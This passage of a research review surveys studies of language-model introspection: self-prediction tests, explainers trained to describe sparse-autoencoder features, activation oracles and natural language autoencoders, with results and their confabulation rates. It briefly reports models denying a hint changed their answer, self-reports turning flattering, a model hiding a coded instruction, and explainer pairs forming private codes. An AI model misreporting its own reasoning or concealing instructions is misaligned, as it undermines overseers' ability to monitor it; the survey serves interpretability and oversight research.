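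*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do, and attributes this to the model's access to the concepts it has learned, but finds no proof that the model is aware of its own processing. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a model which simulates its own answer has privileged access without monitoring anything, because it runs its usual computation and uses the result.

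### Self-prediction without the training

*Me, Myself, and π*, from March 2026, reports that models can pass a version of the test without any self-prediction training. It gave models four tasks:

- Predict a particular word near the start of your own reply.
- Predict which side of an ethical dilemma you would choose after reasoning about it at length.
- Given a text you wrote, work out which of several similar prompts produced it.
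- Write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of yourself to guess.

Averaged over the tasks, models scored higher on their own behaviour than other models did, and the researchers put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at about 2%. Llama 3.3 70B was best at predicting words, with 60.4%, and Grok 4.1 Fast was best at identifying prompts, with 60.7%. All the models scored above 90% on the clue game, so their results there differed little.

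This version is much easier to pass than the original. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the outsider was trained on thousands of examples of M1's behaviour. Here the outsiders had no examples of the behaviour they were predicting, which may be why they lost. The comparison also doesn't control for similarity between the models. Two copies of a model that associate the same things with "volcano" will do well at the clue game without any self-knowledge.

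The results on ethical dilemmas seem to contradict the earlier failures on long outputs. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which a panel of three models disagreed most. They asked each model for an immediate answer, then for a forecast of what it would conclude after careful reasoning, and then to reason it through. If a model's immediate answer gives option A a 50% chance, its forecast gives 75%, and it settles on 80% after reasoning, then the forecast was closer to its final view than the immediate answer was. GPT-5.2 showed this pattern clearly.

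*Me, Myself, and π* concludes that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour. But asking a model what it would conclude after careful thought may just make it answer more carefully, which would be a simpler explanation. The researchers' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. When the model made a forecast, it spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, and the researchers suggest that this led to a broader analysis. They could have tested the two explanations by asking for an immediate but careful answer, without mentioning the model's future self, and checking whether it came as close as the forecast to the model's conclusion after careful thought.

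Their other experiment shows how ordinary fine-tuning can produce apparent self-prediction. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer 500 questions with replies whose first or second word was one of 50 randomly chosen labels. They never trained it to predict anything. Afterwards, when they showed it a question and asked "What will my first word likely be?", it named the trained label more often than before.

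This may reflect a learned association between each question and a label rather than self-knowledge. The model would then produce the label even when the question appears inside a request for a prediction. The researchers made this more likely by restricting the model's output to the 50 labels. To block this shortcut, Binder and colleagues had asked for a property of the answer. The researchers themselves describe the association as a "rational explanation for current introspective capabilities". If they are right, a correct self-prediction may show only that the model answered the question inside the request, without predicting its own behaviour.

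### Single answers and general tendencies

Later experiments mostly find that models can learn to predict their own behaviour but have no consistent advantage in doing so. Without training, their predictions can be badly wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a maths problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. When asked, both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

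Zeng and colleagues trained three smaller models to make such predictions more accurately. But when they trained models from the Qwen and Llama families on each other's behaviour, the stronger Qwen model predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. One pair, however, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed an advantage for self-prediction when the task was to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer.

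*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the strongest result in the other direction, though it tested explanations instead of direct predictions. A model's explanation of its own answer helped a third model predict the first model's behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. Some of the advantage may have come from the model's access to its written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, also showed the advantage. But the competing explanations all came from other model families, so explanations from a near-identical model might have helped as much.

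In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether learning to predict one answer teaches a model anything about its general tendencies. They repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models. On properties outside the training set, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% and Qwen3-30B from 34.2% to 70.2%. The other two improved less. These results show that the skill can be trained, but not whether another model could have learned to make the same predictions.

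They then asked the same models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. The correlation between reported and measured behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. A model could therefore become much better at predicting its answer to a particular prompt while learning almost nothing about how it tends to behave.

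Without training, the models' general reports showed no knowledge specific to themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar showed 12 model configurations the exact test questions and asked how they would behave, the average correlation between the answers and the models' real behaviour was 0.24. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave a correlation of 0.28. Mentioning the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering.

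Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for the difference, which they label as interpretation. When a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it is about to give, and training only has to connect that information to a report. How often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations also follows from its weights, but no single run computes that rate, so the activations may contain no information about it. In that case, training can only teach the model to memorise the rate.

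## Training a model to describe its own features and computations

A model can predict its own answer without being able to describe how it arrives at it. Li and colleagues (posted November 2025, revised February 2026) trained explainer models to give such descriptions. The explainers learned to answer three kinds of question about a target model: what sort of text activates one of its internal features, how swapping one of its activations affects the output, and how removing a hint from the prompt affects the output. Some explainers started as copies of the target and others as different models, so the experiments also test for privileged access.

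### Where the correct answers come from

Nobody knows what most of a model's activations represent, so people can't write the correct answers by hand. Li and colleagues took them from interpretability tools. They ran the target model with and without a hint to find out what the hint did. They replaced an activation and recorded the new output to find out what the activation did. For features, they used descriptions that another language model had written after reading text that activates each feature.

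They then fine-tuned the explainer to reproduce these answers by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones:

loss = average over all questions of −log P(tool's answer | question)

P is the probability that the explainer assigns to the tool's answer. The loss on a question is about 0.1 if P is 0.9 and about 2.3 if P is 0.1. Training therefore pushes the explainer to agree with the tool, whether or not the tool is right. This is a problem for features, because their descriptions are another model's guesses, but not for hints and swaps, where the tool's answer records what the target did.

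### What a feature is

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, because each often responds to unrelated concepts. Researchers get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum:

activation ≈ constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Each v is a feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers the same length as the activation. Each f is that feature's strength on the current text, and nearly all the strengths are zero. If v₁ represents city names, f₁ is high at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and zero at most other words.

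He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give the loss for training an autoencoder:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature strengths

The reconstruction error is small when the sum closely matches the original activation. The other term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The training needs no labels. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), it also takes orders of magnitude less computation than training the language model.

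An autoencoder finds features but doesn't describe them. Li and colleagues used a published set of features for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, about 131,000 per layer, and took the descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database. A language model writes such descriptions by reading the passages on which a feature is strongest and summarising what they have in common.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that many of these features may be illusory or have no effect on the model's output. Even a correct description shows only what activates a feature, which doesn't establish that the model used it to reach an answer.

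### Putting a vector where a word goes

A feature is a list of numbers, or vector, so the researchers can't type it into a prompt. They write a question such as "What does ▢ mean at layer 12?", let the explainer convert the words to numbers as usual, and then replace the placeholder's numbers with the feature's vector. The explainer's layers process the vector along with the rest of the question, and the explainer learns to reply "city names". It never receives the passages that Neuronpedia's description summarises.

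An explainer model can take another model's activations as direct input if both models use the same number of values per token. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 and the larger Llama-3.1-70B uses 8,192. To let the larger model explain the smaller one, Li and colleagues added a matrix that converts the 4,096 values into 8,192, and trained it together with the explainer.

A language model can describe its own features and computations to a small extent without being trained to do so. In a method called SelfIE, researchers insert a vector into a question about the meaning of a word and let the model answer.

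### How well the explainers described features

Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features of Llama-3.1-8B held out of training. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rated each new description's similarity to Neuronpedia's from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the ratings and multiplied by 100. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A lookup method that copied the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and Llama without this training scored 40.1.

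The judge was lenient because its instructions told it to give the top rating in borderline cases between the top two. It was better at ranking descriptions than at rating them. When a person compared 100 pairs, the judge's preference matched the person's exactly in 64 and was the opposite in only 3. The ranking of the explainers is therefore more trustworthy than an absolute score such as 76% correct.

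The copy's advantage was much larger when data was scarce. With 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama scored roughly 54 points, Qwen 25 and the lookup method 32. These were 71%, 35% and 55% of their respective final scores. At this stage, Qwen was worse than untrained Llama, while trained Llama nearly matched the lookup method's score on the full data. This may be the most useful result for a developer, because good descriptions are expensive to produce.

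The reference descriptions are often wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. They attributed 43.5% of the zeros to bad reference descriptions, about 27% to failures of the explainer, 18% to features that almost never activate, and 11% to the judge's mistakes. For example, Neuronpedia's description linked one feature to computational and algorithmic terms, but the feature activates on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, and the judge scored that description at zero.

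To avoid relying on the faulty references, the researchers also used a simulator, a model that reads a description and predicts how active the feature will be at each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, again scaled to 100. The copy of Llama scored 45.1, slightly higher than the 43.3 scored by the Neuronpedia descriptions it was trained on.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found a larger gain with Llama-3.3-70B. They had a model write texts to fit each description and checked whether the feature responded. The feature responded to 70% of the texts based on the descriptions their training produced and 50% of those based on the training labels. They compare this to fitting a line through noisy measurements. The line can be closer to the truth than most of the points because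 the errors in individual labels partly cancel out.

He and colleagues used such a measurement in the training itself. Their explainer proposes several descriptions of a feature, another model writes texts to fit each one, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature in the target model. Training then favours the description whose texts activate the feature most strongly over plausible-sounding ones whose texts activate it less. One feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B had a Neuronpedia label about programming and web development in general, but a text written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. The trained explainer connected the feature to Dart, a programming language, and a text about Dart activated it strongly.

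On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, He and colleagues' descriptions scored 46.1 on a test of whether text written from a description activates the feature. Neuronpedia's default descriptions scored 21.0, and those by the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.0. An explainer trained on measured activity should be less likely to reproduce a fluent but false label.

### Swapping Paris for Rome

Activation patching means replacing an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding one from another run. The target model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Li and colleagues ran the same model on "Rome is the capital of" and saved the activation at "Rome". They then reran the Paris sentence with the saved activation in place of the one at "Paris". If the answer becomes "Italy", the swapped activation affects which country the model names.

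In the test data for Llama-3.1-8B, swaps at the end of the sentence's subject changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases in the first quarter of the layers, but in only 21 of 77 cases in the last quarter. By the last quarter, the model has probably passed the information on to later words.

The explainer receives the Paris sentence, the position and layers of the swap, and the saved activation as a vector in place of a word. It has to predict whether the output changes and what the output will be. The prompt limits the target to five countries and "unknown". An exact match requires both parts to be right:

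| Target | Its own copy, untrained | Its own copy, trained | The other model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 48.6% | 41.7% |

Each model explains itself better than the other model does, but about half or more of each model's lead doesn't depend on reading the swapped activation. When the researchers trained explainers that never received the activation vector, Qwen still got 59.9% of its own swaps right, and Llama got 45.2% of its own right. Both scores are higher than the other model's score on the same swaps with the vector.

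An explainer without the vector can learn that early swaps at the subject usually change the answer and late ones usually don't. A different model could learn the same rule, so the rule doesn't explain why a copy of the target does better. The copy probably does better because it would complete the sentence as the target does. This would resemble the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suspect in their experiments.

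### Removing a hint

For the hint task, Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, and added a hint that named one of the four letters at random. Qwen was told directly, "The answer is B". Llama was told only that B was the answer to a previous, unrelated question, but still changed its answer on 518 of 1,395 test questions. Qwen changed its answer on 929.

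The explainer reads the question with its hint, but no vector, and predicts what the target model would answer without the hint. Training raised Qwen's exact match in predicting its own answers from 8.9% to 83.4%. Llama, trained on the same record of Qwen's behaviour, reached 58.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama's exact match rose from 8.1% to 63.8%, and Qwen reached 56.7%.

Training clearly corrected a false self-description here. In an earlier version of the experiment, untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases, so it almost always denied the hint's influence. But that version gave a different result on privileged access. Qwen's predictions of Llama's responses to hints were exactly right in 33.1% of cases, compared with only 18.2% for Llama's predictions of its own responses. *Would this change your answer?* later trained the same two models to predict the effects of other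 changes to a prompt. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that other model did.

The task format may also favour the copy. The correct reply contains the letter that the target chooses without the hint, whether or not the hint changed its answer. A copy of Qwen can find that letter by answering the question and ignoring the hint, then predict a change whenever its letter differs from the hinted one. A random letter should differ from Qwen's own choice about three-quarters of the time, and Qwen changed its answer on two-thirds of the questions, so it must have followed the hint in most cases where the two differed. On these figures, this rule would correctly predict whether the answer changes roughly nine times in ten.

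Llama's knowledge differs from Qwen's, so it picks different letters, which puts it at a disadvantage when explaining Qwen. The scores fit this account. In naming the letter Qwen would pick, Qwen was right 90.6% of the time and Llama 71.6%. When Llama was the target, it beat Qwen by 7.5 points on naming the letter but by only 2.9 points on predicting whether the answer would change.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much the model's original processing adds to such a prediction. They trained monitors to detect whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original run, and others read only those from a rerun with altered wording, formatting or instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, access to the original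 run added at most 0.014 over the best alternative, so most of the information was also available from rerunning a model on similar text.

The trained explainer could still help a user by revealing that a hint had changed Qwen's answer from C to B, which Qwen would otherwise have denied. But it can't show which answer is right.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

Qwen's lower score on features could mean a model has special knowledge of itself. It could also mean that Qwen represents things differently from Llama and has to learn a translation first. Li and colleagues included several relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, which help separate these explanations. Llama-3-8B is the previous version, with the same architecture and very similar training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the target after further training to follow instructions.

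The table gives their simulator scores as explainers of Llama-3.1-8B. Besides features, the researchers tested them on whole activations, which mix many features, and on the differences between activations from paired sentences, such as the ones about Paris and Rome. The explainers had seen neither kind of input in training.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
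| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Llama-3-8B, which is close to the kind of near-identical model that Song, Mahowald and Hu wanted in such comparisons, did about as well as the target itself. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-trained version scored 57.1 with the judge and its own copy scored 43.5, so by definition Gemma-2-9B did not show privileged access. Li and colleagues think the extra abilities from instruction training outweighed the slight mismatch between the two models.

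The 70B model provides the best evidence for translation. With a converter that started from random numbers, it scored 63.9 with the judge, compared with 76.2 for the small model. The researchers then ran the same text through both models and fitted the converter's matrix in advance, so that it turned the small model's activations into approximations of the large model's. This raised the score to 74.1, closing about five-sixths of the gap. By the simulator's measure, the large model now described features as well as the small one did. Qwen's converter was never fitted this way, so its score of 70.3 may understate how well an outside model can do.

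The advantage on whole activations is harder to dismiss. Alignment raised the 70B model's score on them from 12.6 to 33.8, still below the copy's 49.7 and even untrained Llama's 43.3. But a single matrix is a crude translation, and a better one might narrow the gap.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tried a similar translation with Google's Gemma 3 models. They trained the 27B model to describe its own features, then fitted a converter for each smaller model's activations using ordinary text and no feature labels. On their main test set, the 27B model's descriptions of the 1B model's features agreed with the reference labels 18.2% of the time, against 17.6% for the 1B model's own descriptions. The 4B model described its own features better than the 27B model did, with 37.6% agreement against 32.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.6-point difference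 means little, but the 27B model also did better on the other two sets of 1B features. Apparently, a strong model with a converter can at least match a weak model at describing the weak model's features, but it can't do the same for a somewhat stronger one.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also found that one shared explainer, with a separate converter for each model, was competitive with self-explanation across model families.

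Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's, and they use this similarity to measure privileged access. Singh and colleagues attribute a model's advantage in explaining itself to the architecture and don't consider it evidence of introspection, because a model already works with its own activations, while another model must first align itself with them. The results for Llama-3-8B and the aligned 70B model favour their interpretation. This disagreement hardly matters to a developer, because a copy of the target is already aligned and needs far fewer labelled examples than another model.

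### A copy that describes the original

Li and colleagues froze the target and trained a copy to describe it, so the two models' weights differ after training. The copy might correctly describe the original's feature for city names even if training had altered its own version of that feature. The experiments don't test descriptions of the trained copy, so they show self-description only in a loose sense. The separation is less of a problem with an adapter, because switching the adapter off restores the target. Llama with a trained adapter scored 45.6 on features by the simulator's measure, about the same as with full training.

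Pepper and colleagues left the whole model frozen and trained only a small conversion that acts on the vector before the model reads it:

inserted vector = α × feature + b

Here α is a single number and b is a list of numbers that stays the same for every feature. Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,097 trained parameters for this, compared with about eight billion in the model itself. The model that writes the description is identical to the model it describes.

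The conversion can greatly improve the model's descriptions. One feature in Pepper and colleagues' data responds to code for handling events, such as a program's reaction to a mouse click. Its training label mentioned only completing a code snippet, and 50 other features had the same label. Without the conversion, the model described the feature as a small hill, a device for detecting events or a formal meeting, depending on how strongly the researchers inserted it. With a slightly larger version of the conversion, the model described event-handling code every time, and 98% to 100% of the texts written to fit these descriptions activated the feature. The researchers chose this example because it was especially clear, but they found dozens of features with similarly extreme improvements.

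They also tried the method on activations from ordinary questions. Asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. For 500 such questions, the researchers generated descriptions at every layer and word, and looked for the unmentioned link (here, Plato). At least one description named it for 91.0% of the questions, up from 56.4% without training. But even where both methods found the link, only 4.3% of the trained method's descriptions contained it, so someone who didn't already know what to look for could easily miss it.

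The list b accounts for about 85% of the improvement in the loss on features kept out of training, though it contains no information about any particular feature. Its main effect is to make the model's output look like a feature description. When Pepper and colleagues inserted a vector of zeros, which represents no feature, the model still wrote a generic description in the style of the training labels.

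## Turning activations into text: activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

A description of a vector of zeros is easy to dismiss, because the researchers know there was nothing to describe. With an activation from an ordinary conversation, nobody knows in advance what a correct description would say. Researchers have tried three main ways of training a model to put such activations into words:

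| Method | What training changes | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SelfIE | As few as d + 1 numbers, where d is the length of the activation | Matching a known label |
| Activation oracle | An adapter on a copy of the target model | Matching the known answer to a question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the target model | Text from which the second copy can rebuild the activation |

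All three produce fluent text, and all three sometimes confabulate.

### A frozen model and a few thousand numbers

Untrained SelfIE works only when researchers insert a vector at a strength within a narrow range, which differs for each vector. Pepper and colleagues warn that outside this range, the answer can be fluent but unrelated to the vector. In their trained version, the list b makes the strength matter less.

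Pepper and colleagues also trained it on topics. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia articles, recorded the activation at the end of each prompt and subtracted the average. To test it on topics outside the training set, they used the model's description as a search query and checked whether the right topic came first. With six attempts per topic, it did for 79% of topics, compared with 1% for untrained SelfIE. Replacing the d + 1 numbers with a full matrix of 16.8 million raised this to 94%, but a matrix of that size overfitted badly when they trained it on features.

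The descriptions can go beyond the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", four of five descriptions used the term "backpropagation". But a description can be roughly on topic and still contain a false detail. One on the project page reads "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". Historians usually consider the Battle of Leyte Gulf the largest, so either the place or the battle is wrong.

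### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers whatever question a user asks about an activation. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this task in 2024 under the name LatentQA, and trained a model for it on questions about hidden instructions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to about a million examples of three kinds:

- The target model has an instruction such as "talk like a pirate", and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's tone or rules.
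- The target reads a text, and the oracle answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a film review is positive.
- The target reads part of a longer text, and the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after that part. Any text can supply such examples without human labelling.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

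new activation = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. Training is cheap: an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on tasks unlike those in training. In one, other researchers had fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another, a Llama model followed a coded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, and the best earlier tool did so in 52%.

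The oracle also had to identify how fine-tuning had changed models trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. It averaged 2 out of 5, the same as a specialised method. A score of 2 means it identified the subject, such as risky finance, but did not report that anything was wrong with the model. The oracles matched or beat the best rival method on three of the four main tasks.

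Despite these gains, a user who asks for the Taboo word will still get a wrong answer about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracles never learned to express uncertainty, so they often answer when their confidence is low.

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, had little success with the public Qwen3 oracles. They judged 49.4% of the answers to be generic. When asked what a model was uncertain about, an oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often made up. For example, while a model worked on circular arrangements of plates, the oracle started discussing the letters in "BANANA".

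### Inferring the answer from the text

Even a correct answer may tell the user little about the target. Suppose the target processes the words "United States", and an explainer with access to its activations outputs that the currency is the dollar. The explainer may have decoded "dollar" from the activations, or it may have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the rest from its own knowledge. Researchers use the term "text inversion" for recovering the input words from the activations.

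In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on six kinds of factual question. They compared a LatentQA explainer, which received Llama-3.1-8B's activations, with an ordinary copy of Llama that received only the text. Both averaged 64%. They then trained a separate model to recover the text from the activations, and gave the recovered text to ordinary Llama. On currency questions, this method scored 82% and the explainer scored 79%. An explainer could therefore do well on these questions without learning anything about the target model beyond the text the target had read.

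Millicent Li and colleagues also invented people, gave them attributes such as a country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. When the attributes were invented too, the explainers got every question wrong, although the target had learned the answers. The researchers then taught the biographies to the explainer instead of the target. A faithful explainer would have scored zero, because the target knew nothing about these people. But the LatentQA explainer gave the answers from the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, so it was reporting its own knowledge as the target's.

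Activation oracles did somewhat better in a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on information about invented people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked an oracle trained on the original model about that person. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14%, compared with 5% without training, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the answers, so the oracles must have extracted some of them from the activations. The same is true of the Taboo words. But a user can't tell from a single answer whether it came from the activation, the surrounding text or the oracle's general knowledge.

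The training makes text inversion more likely because about 600,000 of the million examples reward the oracle for guessing nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changed the training data to discourage this shortcut and to include text written by the target model. It reports modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Training a natural language autoencoder requires no known answers, because it tests only whether the text contains enough information to reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it on Claude models, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Slava Chalnev, an independent researcher, arrived at a similar design around the same time.

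The method uses three copies of a language model. The target stays frozen and supplies an activation h. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads those passages, without seeing h, and produces its own version, ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. At the same time, training adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately from the verbalizer's texts.

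This loss doesn't require the text to be readable. The verbalizer also can't interpret activations from the middle of a model at first, and writes nonsense. In early runs without further preparation, some autoencoders ended up writing garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore cut off ordinary documents at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would have to be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style.

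The autoencoder therefore first learns to imitate guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given the documents but not the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average error of the reconstructor ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activation)

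If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor gives an error of 3, the fraction of the error removed is 0.7. The autoencoders reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The score applies to a whole text, so a false sentence lowers it only by making the reconstruction worse. For example, if the target is processing a passage about the court of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king who never appears in it. If the reconstructor ignores the name, the score doesn't change. A false detail can even improve the score. The verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 generated a false statement that one such passage mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a royal chronicle, but the title still points the reconstructor towards Korean court records.

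Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing an activation from a text shows that the text is sufficient to identify the activation, but that the text can still wrongly describe what the activation does.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much individual claims in an explanation affect the reconstructed activation. He took explanations from a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The original explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference when changed. This is a lower bound, because the test detected a known topic in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the text barely affected the score, but hiding its content words ruined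 it, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the text's general subject.

Dingeto also found that a false word can become a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. He built small artificial settings in which he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer adopted false wording that its own reconstructor relied on, but a separately trained reconstructor mostly did not respond to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the scores only slightly, so private codes are probably not the main problem there.

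In one experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started an autoencoder on false descriptions. They told Claude to write nonsense related to each text, then trained on Qwen2.5-7B as usual. The finished autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one that had started normally. Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

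Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true statements accounted for most of the score. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which is about that last word, still reached 0.67.

Training removes some kinds of nonsense. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, and the sentence had vanished from the output after 100 of 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the input text can survive because it gives the reconstructor information about the activation.

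### How often the explanations are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims that the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder made about the text the target model had processed. Zhang and Turner report that in this analysis, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details were. Many of the false claims were still related to the text.

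The public autoencoders for smaller models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each explanation into claims and compare them with the source text. They also asked a judge that saw only the explanation to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Continuations picked correctly |
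|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

An explanation can therefore be very informative and mostly false. According to one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation correctly described the passage as being about someone's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

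A claim that the input doesn't support can still be true of the activation. A model can represent things that its input never mentions, such as a word it plans to write, and this method could count a correct report of one as unsupported. This caveat doesn't apply to the Kristopher Ellis example, though.

More training does not seem to stop confabulation, and may worsen it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults rose with the reconstruction score. Zhang and Turner saw plausible claims fall from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain why their results differ, but none found that confabulation clearly fell as reconstruction improved.

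Lek and colleagues propose changing the reward. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west, and the explanation narrows it down to east or west. That is useful, but the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so it doesn't improve the reconstructor's single best guess. Their Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation. If the blurred copy points north-east, the explanation rules out north and earns a reward. Across the three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, with little loss of useful information.

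Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to:

- read explanations for their themes and distrust specific details;
- give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, since these are more often true;
- compare claims about the input with the input itself;
- confirm any important finding by another method.

They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

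In these checks, the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, which users can already read. The tool is worth having for its claims about what the model is planning or suspects. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says those claims may contain the same kinds of error and are harder to verify.

### Changing the explanation to change the model

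A claim about the target's plans has better support if editing it produces the predicted change in behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the target's activation:

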